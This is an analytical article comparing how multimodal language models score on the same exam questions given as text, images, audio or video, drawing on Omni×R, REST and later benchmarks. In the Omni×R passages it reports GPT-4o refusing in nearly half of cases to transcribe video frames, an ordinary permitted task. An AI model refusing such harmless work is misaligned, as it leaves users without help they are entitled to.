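The strangest results were on video, where the extraction request raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 18.6% to 59.3%, although only 4.3% of its direct responses were bare answers. It could evidently recover most of the words from the frames but didn't use them when solving the problem directly. GPT-4o fell from 53.1% to 25.0%. Chen and colleagues found that in over 46.8% of cases it replied to the extraction request with a refusal such as "I'm sorry" or said it was unable to extract the text, yet it had answered more than half of the same videos correctly without being asked to transcribe them. Even if all its correct answers came from the questions it didn't refuse, it got only about 47% of those right, so its transcripts were probably poor as well.

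A low score after transcription is therefore weak evidence that a model can't read its input, since it may not have attempted to, while a large gain is stronger evidence that it can.

### Mixing modalities in one question

Chen and colleagues also kept the question and options as text and gave only the instruction to think step by step as an image, an audio recording or a video. Pro's score fell by 1.4 to 3.4 points and Flash's by 1.6 to 3.1. The smallest of these drops could be due to chance.

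Chen and colleagues think the models mostly treated the spoken and filmed instructions as irrelevant noise, although the results could suggest that the models follow them almost as well as typed ones. Both models may reason about a typed exam question by default, in which case ignoring the instruction would barely hurt their performance. A run with no instruction would have helped to show whether the models followed the instructions or ignored them, but the paper doesn't include one.

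Splitting the question itself had much larger effects. In one condition, the question was a video and the options were an audio recording. Another combined an image with an audio recording, presumably with the question and options split the same way.

| Form of the question | Gemini 1.5 Pro (%) | Gemini 1.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All text | 77.5 | 69.9 |
| All image | 57.3 | 36.3 |
| All audio | 56.6 | 53.9 |
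| Image and audio | 61.8 | 49.1 |
| All video | 36.3 | 15.1 |
| Video and audio | 40.1 | 25.9 |

Pro scored 37.4 points lower on video and audio combined than on text, and Flash scored 44.0 points lower. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of integrating the two sources, but both models did better on the combination than when the entire question was a video, Flash by 10.8 points. Pro also scored higher on image and audio combined than on either alone. If combining modalities were a serious difficulty in itself, the combined scores should be lower than the single-modality scores.

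A simpler explanation is that the model struggled with video, and moving the options into a recording reduced how much it had to get from video. Separating the options from the question may also have helped, as it did in the layout test. Integration could still hurt performance by less than these changes improve it, and the design can't measure the effects separately.

### Have the drops shrunk since 2024?

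No one appears to have published a repeat of the full four-way test on omni models from 2025 or 2026, including the strongest current ones. When Cho and Park reviewed earlier work on cross-modal inconsistency in November 2026, they still cited Omni×R as the study for omni models. Newer studies cover two or three of the four modalities, or use easier problems.

Developers' own evaluations don't compare the same exam question across text, image, audio and video. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* covers all four, but with different benchmarks for each. *MMAO-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from a team at the Chinese company Meituan, also uses different questions for each modality. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.1 on its visual questions and 78.7 on its audio ones, but since the questions differ, the similar scores don't show that the model handles the two modalities alike. *XModBench* (2025)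 matches content across text, sound and vision, but it has no video version of a written exam question.

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made a fairly close comparison for images in *Reading, Not Thinking*. They gave seven models the same exams as typed text and as images of that text. In one image condition, the instruction stayed in text, as in Omni×R, and in the other it was part of the image. GPQA in the table is a set of graduate-level science questions.

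| Accuracy (%) | All text | Question in image, instruction typed | All in image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, MMLU | 92.3 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| GPT-5.2, GPQA | 81.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.2, GSM8K | 95.8 | 85.1 | 96.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, GSM8K | 95.3 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MMLU | 78.4 | 72.3 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GSM8K | 93.6 | 39.6 | 30.7 |

GPT-5.2, OpenAI's model from December 2025, loses about one point on MMLU and GPQA when the questions are shown as images instead of text. GPT-4o lost 11.4 points on Omni×R. MMLU has fewer options per question than MMLU-Pro, so there is less to read, but the drop is just as small on GPQA, which is harder than either. The image penalty has nearly disappeared on these exams, except on GSM8K when the problem is an image and the instruction is typed, where GPT-5.2 loses 10.7 points. Misreading the problem is probably not the reason, because it scored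 96.5% when the image also contained the instruction.

The penalty varies widely among small open models. InternVL3.5-8B does equally well on GSM8K in all three conditions, while Qwen3-VL-8B loses 62.9 points when everything is in the image. Across the exams that Sun and colleagues examined, the Qwen model's responses averaged 618 characters for text and 32 for images. This resembles how Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model from a different company, tended to answer without showing its working.

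The closest newer test with audio uses multiplication. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, generated 10,000 problems and presented them as typed text, images and, for models that accept it, speech. They wrote the numbers both as numerals and as words. They measured each problem's difficulty by its load, which is the total number of digits in the two factors times the number of nonzero digits. For 47 × 36, the load is 4 × 4 = 16. They then fitted a curve to each model's results to estimate the load at which it would get half the problems right, where a higher value is better.

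| Load at 50% accuracy | Numerals, typed | Numerals, image | Words, typed | Words, image | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.4 | 52.9 | 52.6 | 52.6 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 60.6 | – |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.9 | 61.9 | 65.3 | 50.8 | – |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well in every modality. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in any modality up to a load of 100. When Balter and colleagues extended the range, it began to make mistakes only at a load of about 360, which means multiplying two ten-digit numbers. It also wrote at least ten times as much output as the other models, so it presumably worked through the multiplication at length in every modality.

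GPT-4o lost 11.4 points on Omni×R's images but shows almost no difference between modalities on multiplication, even in audio, where a separate audio version was tested. These results may therefore not show as much progress since Gemini 1.5 as they seem to. A multiplication problem is short, has no answer options and contains little to misread. Balter and colleagues found that the models perceived the numbers with over 99% accuracy in every modality. Equal scores on multiplication therefore don't mean that a model would do equally well across modalities on a long exam question.

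Newer models aren't necessarily consistent, even on this task. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 are much better than GPT-4o at typed multiplication, but both get worse when the numbers appear as words in an image. Grok's 50% point falls from 65.3 for typed number words to 50.8 for the same words in an image, slightly below GPT-4o's.

At least one omni model from 2025 still scores much lower when harder mathematics questions are spoken. In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026), Qwen2.5-Omni-7B averages 19.7 points below a text baseline on spoken mathematics questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost a similar 20.9 points on Omni×R's recordings, although the models and questions are different. The recent tests of exam questions as images and of spoken arithmetic have no video version, so they don't show whether the largest drops in Omni×R have shrunk.

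## Problems spread across video frames

A still image gives a model the whole question at once, but a video may spread it over many frames, so the model has to read each piece and combine the pieces in order. The model also receives only the frames the software samples.

Omni×R's synthetic videos show one word per frame at one frame per second, so a 60-word question becomes 60 frames. Google's documentation gave a figure of 258 tokens per frame for Gemini, so those frames take up 15,480 tokens, while the typed question would need perhaps 80. The converter splits the text at spaces, so it spreads the formula in the camera-cost question, C(x) = 2 + x³, over five frames, one of which contains only a plus sign.

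### What sampling leaves out

Chen and colleagues sampled the videos at the rate the words changed, so Gemini should have received every word. At half that rate, the camera-cost question would begin "The cost producing cameras C(x) 2 x³", and the model would have to guess the missing plus sign.

GPT-4o's limit of 250 images is enough for the average question of 117 words, but a 300-word question would lose 50 frames. If those came from the end, they would contain answer options. Yet GPT-4o scored 53.1% on the videos, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received all the frames, scored 36.3%. Missing frames are therefore unlikely to be the main reason models did so badly.

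Sampling matters more in ordinary videos, where events aren't timed to match the sampling rate. *Moment-Video* (2026) tests models with questions about events that last only a moment. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.9% at one frame per second and 36.3% at eight, and GPT-5.4 rose from 20.4% to 29.8%. Long videos have a similar problem because a fixed number of frames covers more time. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 video benchmarks, 30 of which had videos averaging at least five minutes. On 18 of those 30, Gemini 3.5 Flash gained at least five points from more frames, and on nine it was still improving at 600 frames. Sparse sampling will capture an equation that stays on a blackboard for a minute but may miss a line that the teacher wipes off after two seconds.

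### More words in each frame

Chen and colleagues also made videos with two, four and eight words per frame, and tested both Gemini models on them using direct answering and extract-then-answer. The last row gives the earlier scores for the whole question in one image.

| Accuracy (%) | Pro, direct | Pro, transcribed first | Flash, direct | Flash, transcribed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word per frame | 36.3 | 48.6 | 15.1 | 42.8 |
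| 2 words | 42.1 | 58.7 | 17.5 | 53.4 |
| 4 words | 46.3 | 59.3 | 23.9 | 55.3 |
| 8 words | 47.9 | 61.4 | 27.1 | 58.2 |
| Single image | 57.3 | 68.7 | 36.3 | 61.3 |

Showing eight words per frame instead of one raised Pro's direct score by 11.6 points and Flash's by 12.0, a little over half of each model's gap between the one-word video and the single image. Splitting the text across more frames clearly lowers scores. Chen and colleagues think the models benefit from more context in each frame, but videos with more words per frame are also shorter and take up less of the model's input, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

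The advantage of transcribing first didn't shrink as each frame held more words. For Pro, it was 12.3 points with one word per frame and 13.5 with eight. For Flash, it was 27.7 and 31.1. If the models answered badly only because the words were scattered, transcription should have helped less once each frame held a whole phrase. They seem to have a separate problem using what they read. Part of Flash's problem is probably its habit of giving only a final answer to video questions, although Chen and colleagues report the frequency of such answers only for videos with one word per frame.

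When GPT-4o had to transcribe first, it often refused, and it scored 28 points lower than when it answered directly. Chen and colleagues counted refusals by searching its replies for four phrases, such as "unable to process". They found at least one of these in over 46.8% of the samples, but this method would have missed refusals worded differently.

A model that has only its own refusal to work from can do little more than guess, and guessing gets about 10% of ten-option questions right. If GPT-4o guessed on 46.8% of the questions, it must have answered about 38% of the others correctly to reach 25.0% overall. The refusals would then account for about 20 of the 28 points it lost, assuming the refused questions were no harder than the rest. The other 8 points would come from poor transcripts.

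Some errors happen within a single frame. In the percentage problem from Omni×R, "4(3/4)" contains no space, so it would have appeared whole in one frame, yet GPT-4o read it as 4/3. It also ignored the percent sign, which would have had its own frame. But it did the same when it answered from the still image, so that omission may have nothing to do with video.

### Real teaching videos

Omni×R also has a smaller set of 100 real videos about mathematics, physics, chemistry and coding, taken from educational YouTube channels. Two annotators spent about 30 hours each looking through 200 videos for questions that needed substantial reasoning. Each clip had to show everything needed to solve the problem in one or more key frames and could not include the answer. The researchers deliberately left in some irrelevant or misleading frames.

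They then made the other versions by hand:

- For the image, they picked out the key frame, or merged two or three frames if the question was spread over them.
- For the text, five annotators transcribed the question with the help of tools such as Gemini, and turned open-ended questions into multiple-choice ones.
- For the audio, they kept the original soundtrack if it contained the whole question. Often it didn't, because the teacher had said something like "solve the problems in the slide", so they used a synthetic reading of the transcribed text.

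The audio scores therefore mix real classroom speech with text-to-speech recordings. The table shows accuracy in per cent and the drop from text to video in percentage points. It also shows the drop on the word-by-word videos for comparison.

| | Text | Image | Audio | Video | Drop, real video | Drop, word by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86 | 78 | 71 | 64 | 22 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80 | 65 | 64 | 53 | 27 | 54.8 |
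| GPT-4o | 85 | 79 | – | 73 | 12 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 63 | – | 66 | 9 | 54.0 |

All four models lost much less on the real videos. Chen and colleagues explain that a model can answer a question about a real video from one key frame if it finds that frame, whereas no single frame of a word-by-word video contains the whole question. The two sets also contain different questions, and all four models scored higher on the real-video questions even when these were given as text, so the drops in the two columns aren't a controlled comparison.

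In the image version, a person has already found the right frame, which helps show where the loss occurs. Pro lost 8 points between text and image and another 14 between image and video, so most of its drop came from having to find the question in the video or being distracted by the rest of it. GPT-4o lost 6 points at each step, even though the videos average 256 frames, slightly more than it could accept. The longest has 1,326 frames, and GPT-4o could have received less than a fifth of them.

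With only 100 questions, each point is one question. By McNemar's test, the drops for Pro and Flash are statistically significant no matter how the individual answers changed. GPT-4o's 12-point drop is significant only if no more than 30 answers switched between right and wrong, in either direction, and Chen and colleagues don't report that number. GPT-4o-mini's 9-point drop could easily be due to chance.

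The open models lost accuracy even when the question appeared in a single frame. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 79% on text, 52% on images and 27% on video.

Transcribing first was less reliable than on the synthetic set. It raised Flash's video score from 53% to 73% and Pro's from 64% to 71%, but lowered Flash's audio score from 64% to 51% and Pro's from 71% to 55%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the noise and redundancy in real recordings are the cause. Their limit of 1,024 tokens per response may also have contributed. That is enough for roughly five minutes of speech, and the longest recording lasts 22 minutes, so a model could have run out of tokens before it reached the question.

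### Would anyone send a word-by-word video?

Chen and colleagues argue that the synthetic set simulates real use well because the results on the two sets match. The results are similar in that GPT-4o does best and Flash worst on both kinds of video, and all the models do worse on video than on text. But GPT-4o-mini loses six times as much accuracy on the synthetic videos as on the filmed ones, so the synthetic set is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model would lose on a filmed problem.

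The closest everyday equivalents are probably captions that show one word at a time, or video from a phone moved slowly along a line of print. On a blackboard, by contrast, earlier symbols stay visible as new ones are added, so a late frame often contains the whole problem.

Most video benchmarks also depend much less on combining frames in order. Song and colleagues compared shuffled and ordered frames on 51 benchmarks, and models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy after shuffling. Shuffling a video that shows an exam question word by word would turn the question into nonsense. Omni×R's synthetic videos are best treated as a stress test of reconstructing text split across frames.

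### Later tests of mathematics on video

Newer tests of mathematics on video usually lack a typed version of the same problem. The closest test with typed versions, *GSM8K-V* (Yuan, Yan and colleagues, 2025), uses sequences of still pictures. It turns 1,319 school word problems from GSM8K into 5,343 pictures, about four per problem. GPT-4.1 divided each problem into scenes, an image generator drew them, and people checked that the pictures contained the necessary information. A model might have to count crayons in one picture and read their price from a sign in another.

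| Accuracy (%) | Typed problem | Picture sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.7 | 59.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.8 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 30.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 29.6 |

People could solve 91.2% of the problems from the pictures. Splitting a problem over several pictures doesn't seem to be what made it hard, since GPT-4o scored slightly lower, at 27.5%, when the scenes were combined in a single image. Shuffling the pictures lowered GPT-4o's score from 25.1% to 11.4% on 219 problems that depended heavily on the sequence of events.

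Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models fail at visual understanding, not mathematics. They found that only 4.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors were mistakes in setting up equations or calculating. Most came from failing to infer something that the pictures implied, such as a purchase, or from misreading what they showed. But when GPT-4o received captions of the scenes instead of the pictures, it scored only 55.1%, which is 39.8 points below its score on the original text problems. Describing a problem as a series of scenes seems to make it much harder even without images, unless the captions left out too much.

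For *VideoMathQA*, Rasheed, Shaker and colleagues (2025) wrote 420 questions about real videos, from ten-second clips to lectures of over an hour. They chose videos where neither a transcript nor a still frame would be enough to answer the questions. This makes it a good test of video understanding, but it also means that no text version could be equivalent, so they compared the video alone with the video plus subtitles. With subtitles, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, rose from 49.8% to 61.4%, and GPT-4o's rose from 27.1% to 34.3%. Under stricter marking, where a model had to choose the correct answer over each wrong one in separate comparisons, o4-mini gained only 2.7 points.

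Rasheed and colleagues also tested several models with and without written reasoning. On video without subtitles, written reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 20.2% to 27.1% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 28.6% to 35.2%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 26.2% to 24.8%. Random guessing scored 17.4%. Skipping written reasoning can therefore explain only a small part of the difficulty on these videos. Increasing the number of frames from 16 to 768 raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by about five points on clips shorter than 30 seconds and by up to eight on long videos. They found that the most common error was misunderstanding the problem, which included overlooking a detail in the video.

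Soundtracks and subtitles help less in *DataVista* (2026), which tests models on videos that present data. Subtitles raised accuracy by a median of 3.1 points across 19 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.0% in the main test and 73.5% when it received the complete videos with their original sound, still far below the human score of 91.7%.

Whether text helps more than the picture depends on what the text contains. In *BEAKER* (2026), which tests models on chemistry laboratory videos, models did better with written captions than with the videos, and sampling more frames didn't consistently help. But in *MMTutorBench* (2025), which tests mathematics tutoring, models did worse with text extracted from an image than with the image, because the extracted text lost diagrams and the layout of equations.

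Models are now much better at reading a problem from a lecture than at solving it. *LEMON* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can first identify a question shown on screen and then solve it. With 64 frames per video, GPT-4o scored 93.6% on reading and 60.8% on solving, while GPT-5 scored 97.3% and 84.4%. Poor text recognition can't explain most of GPT-4o's errors, but without a typed version of the same problems, we can't tell how many it would also have got wrong in text.

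## Questions shown as images after checking that the model can read them

A model that answers a question wrongly from an image may have misread the question. The main results of REST, a test that van Sprang and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, therefore count only the questions that a model could transcribe perfectly. If misreading causes most cross-modal inconsistency, little inconsistency should remain among those questions.

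The model gets each question in four separate prompts. In one, it only transcribes the image. In the other three, it answers the question from text, from an image, or from a mixture of the two. The mixed version of a multiple-choice question has the question as an image and the options as text. For a word problem, the story is an image and the final question is text. Swapping the formats of the two parts changed accuracy by 1 to 5 points, and neither arrangement was consistently easier.

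The questions come from MMLU, ARC, GSM-Symbolic and the new algebra puzzles, which van Sprang and colleagues call SoEBench. GSM-Symbolic uses GSM8K's word problems with different names and numbers. The images are easy to read because the test leaves out LaTeX and long questions, and 11 of the 15 models transcribed at least 94% of the images perfectly.

### Fifteen models on questions they can read

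The table shows eight of the models. RER and CFR are averages over the four sets of questions, and the last three columns give accuracy on GSM-Symbolic alone. All figures outside the transcription column cover only questions that the model transcribed perfectly.

| Model | Transcribed perfectly (%) | RER (%) | CFR (%) | Text (%) | Mixed (%) | Image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.0 | 90.7 | 8.7 | 95.1 | 93.7 | 94.1 |
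| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.2 | 90.3 | 8.9 | 95.6 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 97.5 | 84.7 | 13.6 | 93.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| InternVL3-14B | 95.3 | 78.4 | 19.6 | 91.2 | 91.9 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.8 | 71.3 | 26.0 | 91.4 | 86.7 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 98.3 | 54.3 | 40.3 | 79.4 | 60.1 | 50.5 |
| Phi-4 | 94.0 | 14.9 | 82.3 | 76.5 | 55.8 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 70.3 | 6.6 | 98.0 | 15.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

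Leaving out the questions that a model misread hardly changes its consistency. The largest effect is on Gemma-3-4B, whose RER rises from 52.3% to 53.9%. Most of the inconsistency therefore comes from questions that the models can transcribe correctly. GPT-5-mini, the most consistent model, still has a CFR of 8.7%. Some of that may be random variation between runs, because it was the only model that van Sprang and colleagues could not run at temperature 0.

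The 6.6% average slightly understates DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's performance because it includes a zero for the algebra puzzles, where the model transcribed nothing correctly and copied the example answer instead. Without the puzzles, its RER would be 8.9%, still the lowest.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has the largest drop in the table, 28.9 points from text to image on GSM-Symbolic. It lost only 3.2 points on MMLU, and it did better from images on the algebra puzzles. Its GSM-Symbolic text score of 79.4% is strangely low, since the older Gemini 1.5 Flash got 96.3% on GSM8K. The marking software may have rejected some correct answers because of their format, or the 1,024-token limit may have cut off some of the working. Accuracy scores alone don't distinguish these problems from mistakes in the mathematics.

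Formatting is probably a minor factor for most models. When Sun and colleagues classified 4,195 wrong answers from their own tests, format errors made up 5.9% of the errors from text and 8.0% of those from images.

### Algebra puzzles that no model had seen

Most models in REST score higher when questions are given as text, but the exam questions may have been in their training data as text. The 150 algebra puzzles, 50 each with three, four and five unknown letters, rule out this prior exposure. On the puzzles, nine of the 15 models scored higher from text and six scored higher from images.

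| Model | Text (%) | Image (%) | Change from text to image (puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 14.0 | 33.3 | +29 |
| Phi-4 | 13.3 | 17.3 | +6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.7 | 97.3 | +1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 62.0 | −5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 87.2 | 75.2 | −18 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 75.2 | 57.4 | −23 |

Many of these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4o-mini solved five fewer puzzles from images than from text. Even if those five were the only results that changed, McNemar's test would give χ² = 16/5 = 3.2, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Phi-4's gain of six would be significant only if it also solved from images every puzzle it had solved from text. That is very unlikely, because it gave the same answer in all three forms to only two of the 150 puzzles.

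Only three models show a difference that is significant no matter how the individual answers changed. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemma-3-4B did worse with images, and InternVL3-2B did much better. Van Sprang and colleagues' conclusion from the puzzles that models "inherently perform better through the text modality" is too strong, because one of the three clear results shows the opposite.

Qwen2.5-VL-32B's text and image scores are within a point of each other on MMLU, ARC and GSM-Symbolic, but on the puzzles its image score is 12 points lower. The model may already have been familiar with the exam questions, which could have hidden a weakness that new problems expose. The puzzles also need longer working than most exam questions, and that alone may make them harder to solve from images.

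### Two ways of transcribing first

Omni×R got large gains on images by having a model transcribe the question and then answer from its own transcript. Van Sprang and colleagues also tried transcribing first, with mixed results.

| Model and questions | Image, direct (%) | Transcribed first (%) | Text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, MMLU | 77.0 | 71.9 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GSM-Symbolic | 50.5 | 59.5 | 79.4 |
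| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, puzzles | 75.2 | 85.2 | 87.2 |
| InternVL3-2B, puzzles | 33.3 | 9.3 | 14.0 |

In the first row, GPT-4o-mini was probably transcribing and solving each question in one response, with the image still in its input, whereas Omni×R used two separate requests. Transcribing first scored 71.9%, compared with 84.4% for the original text. GPT-4o-mini could transcribe all of these questions perfectly, so at temperature 0, sending the transcript as a new text question should have scored about as well as the original text.

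Sun and colleagues tried both procedures. These are their results on GSM8K, with the instruction as text and the problem as an image.

| Model | Image, direct (%) | Transcribe and solve in one response (%) | Two separate requests (%) | Text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 49.5 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.6 | 18.0 | 94.8 | 93.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.5 | 0.0 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
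| GPT-5.2 | 85.1 | 77.9 | 68.2 | 95.8 |

Several models scored very poorly when they had to transcribe a question and answer it in one response. InternVL3-8B scored 0.0% on ARC, where guessing would get about a quarter of the questions right, so it can't have been giving answers that the marking recognised. It may have transcribed each question and stopped. When transcribing and answering were separate requests, the two Qwen models scored about one point above their text results, and InternVL3-8B scored about ten points above.

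GPT-5.2 is a puzzling exception because using two requests lowered its score by 17 points. Poor reading is again unlikely to be the reason, since the model scored 96.5% with everything in the image. It may have solved some problems when asked only to transcribe them, as van Sprang and colleagues saw other models do.

Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, also used two requests, on 500 competition problems from MATH, and ran each test three times. Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 39.9% from images, 52.9% from its own transcripts and 50.9% from the original text. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 70.9%, 76.4% and 75.5%. With transcripts, the two other models they compared this way, both small and open, scored within about a point of their text results.

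Another approach is to have a separate program transcribe the question. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,500 questions, two-thirds of which also come with a picture. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 52.3% when the question was an image and 59.1% when it was text. Transcribing the image with PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a recent OCR model, raised the score to 56.0%, while using the older Tesseract program lowered it to 33.2%. Liu and colleagues take the remaining 3.1-point gap with text as a sign that recognition isn't the whole problem. OCR errors could also explain the gap, especially since some questions contain formulas and code.

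Van Sprang and colleagues argue that OCR can't be the cause of the inconsistency because transcribing first doesn't reliably help. Their results are better evidence that some models do badly when they transcribe and solve in one response. The gains from splitting these tasks into separate requests support their conclusion about OCR more strongly, because a model must be able to read the image to produce a useful transcript.

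### Reading on request and reading while solving

REST's filter can't show whether a model reads an image less carefully when it is solving the problem instead of just copying it out.

Lau and colleagues found that 92.4% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers from images were on problems it had transcribed correctly. The full counts are more useful than this figure, because the model transcribed 484 of the 500 problems correctly and almost any group of its answers would have a similar percentage on correctly transcribed problems.

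| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribed correctly | 351 | 133 |
| Transcribed incorrectly | 5 | 11 |

The model solved 73% of the problems it transcribed correctly and 31% of the others, so misreading probably lowers accuracy. But misreading was rare, and even if correct reading had fixed all 11 wrong answers in the second row, the model would have recovered only 2.2 points, less than half of its 4.7-point drop.

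The same pattern appears in much longer texts. In *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*, Ge (2026) tested models on questions about articles of around 5,900 tokens that were shown as images. Qwen3.8-27B's transcripts recovered 98.7% of the words. Ge then checked the transcripts for the sentences that the model had quoted as evidence when it reasoned from text. The transcripts contained 93.3% of these sentences almost word for word where the model was right from text but wrong from the image, and 94.8% where it was right from both, a difference that could be due to chance. The model could evidently read the sentences it needed but failed to use them well. Another model, Kimi-K3, was as accurate as it was with the original text when Ge gave it its own transcript.

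These results don't rule out brief misreadings during the solution. Sun and colleagues found more reading errors with images than with text. They also found more calculation errors, which rose from 11.1% of all errors with text to 16.7% with images. The shares of errors from faulty reasoning and missing knowledge barely changed. They attribute most of the drop in accuracy to skipped steps, since careful working would catch arithmetic slips.

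REST instructs models to think step by step in every version, which should reduce this problem. But Gemini 1.5 Flash often didn't follow that instruction in Omni×R, and the models in REST may not have either. Another test, *PixelWorld* (2025), found that prompting models to work step by step reduced the drop in accuracy on mathematics and logic problems but didn't eliminate it.

A training experiment by Sun and colleagues gives stronger evidence about whether the failure comes from the image encoder or the backbone. They took Qwen3-VL-8B's correct solutions to GSM8K's text problems and trained the backbone to write the same solutions when given the problems as images, leaving the image encoder unchanged. Accuracy on images of new problems rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, so the encoder must already have been passing on nearly everything the backbone needed.

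But training only the encoder also raised accuracy, to 85.3%. So the original backbone could solve most of the problems from images if it received the words in a more suitable form. The failures seem to come more from a mismatch between the encoder and the backbone, and from a tendency to give short answers to questions shown as images, than from either part alone.

### Resolution, font and colour

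REST+ tests whether the appearance of the text matters. Van Sprang and colleagues took 1,085 MMLU questions and made ten images of each. Nine combine three fonts with resolutions of 50, 100 and 200 dots per inch (DPI), and the tenth has coloured text. The highest RER on REST+ is 72.1%, for InternVL3-14B, and GPT-5-mini's falls to 67.6%. These figures aren't comparable with REST's, because each question now has 11 versions (ten images and the text) instead of three.

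Low resolution affected some models far more than others. This table covers all the questions, including those a model misread.

| Model | Transcribed perfectly, 50 DPI (%) | Transcribed perfectly, 200 DPI (%) | RER, 50 DPI (%) | RER, 200 DPI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.4 | 94.3 | 53.6 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 77.8 | 96.9 | 71.2 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.6 | 97.1 | 71.5 | 83.6 |
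| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 95.1 | 96.3 | 70.6 | 70.9 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed only 57.4% of the images perfectly at 50 DPI, so misreading must account for much of its inconsistency at that resolution. Gemini read nearly all the images at every resolution, and its consistency hardly changed. Van Sprang and colleagues report that consistency was higher at higher resolutions even among perfectly transcribed questions.

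A sharper image often gives the backbone more vectors, but a model doesn't necessarily need them. At 50 DPI, Qwen2.5-VL-32B received an average of 104 vectors per image and 142 for the same question as text, yet it was slightly more accurate from the image. It was the only model to do better with fewer vectors. InternVL3-14B received about 1,600 vectors per image at any resolution, ten times as many as for text.

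The effect of fonts depends on which ones researchers test. In REST+, accuracy for most models varied by less than two points between a plain font, a typewriter font and a cursive one. Sun and colleagues found differences of up to 47 points, with a handwriting font lowering accuracy the most. The results more likely differ because this handwriting font was much harder to read than because REST measures consistency instead of accuracy, as Sun and colleagues suggest. Van Sprang and colleagues also compared accuracy between fonts.

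Liu and colleagues' results fit that explanation. Qwen3-VL-8B did about equally well with three ordinary fonts but fell from 68.5% to 64.5% on MMLU with a brush-script font. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, scored 3.1 points lower on images than on text overall, 7.7 points lower with very small type and 9.2 points lower with brush script.

The evidence that colour helps is weaker. Van Sprang and colleagues report that most models did better with coloured text than with black, and that red or yellow improved some models' accuracy by more than 5%. But they showed each question in only one of six colours, so red and yellow were each tested on about 180 questions. For a model that gets 80% right, a 5% relative improvement is about seven more correct answers out of 180. They also picked out the best colours after seeing the results, which makes a chance effect more likely.

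### Newer models

Most of the models in REST are small, and van Sprang and colleagues limited the stronger ones by setting GPT-5-mini to minimal reasoning and turning off the thinking modes of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They also tried two larger open models, with 72 and 78 billion parameters, but found only slightly less inconsistency.

Later studies cover stronger models from 2025 and 2026. QuALITY in the table is Ge's set of questions about long articles.

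| Model | Questions | Text (%) | Image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | MATH-500 | 95.9 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPQA | 82.0 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | MATH-500 | 97.0 | 94.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | GPQA | 73.9 | 65.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | MATH-500 | 96.7 | 94.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | GPQA | 76.1 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | VISTA-Bench | 81.9 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | VISTA-Bench | 69.5 | 57.8 |
| Kimi-K3 | QuALITY | 95.1 | 92.0 |
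| Qwen3.8-27B | QuALITY | 92.7 | 88.2 |

The drops are mostly small, but none of these models does as well from images as from text. Lau and colleagues' three models lost two to three points on MATH-500 and four to ten on the harder GPQA. MATH-500 may understate the problem, because few of its questions are difficult for a model that gets 97% of them right. GPQA also contains a lot of scientific notation, so misreading could matter more there than in REST.

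GPT-5.2 lost 13.0 points on VISTA-Bench's text-only questions when they were shown as images, falling from 83.2% to 70.2%. In Sun and colleagues' tests it lost only 1.4 points on MMLU, even though VISTA-Bench's text-only questions also come from MMLU. Its text score was also nine points lower on VISTA-Bench, so the two tests probably differed in their settings or the difficulty of their questions, and perhaps in how much reasoning they allowed.

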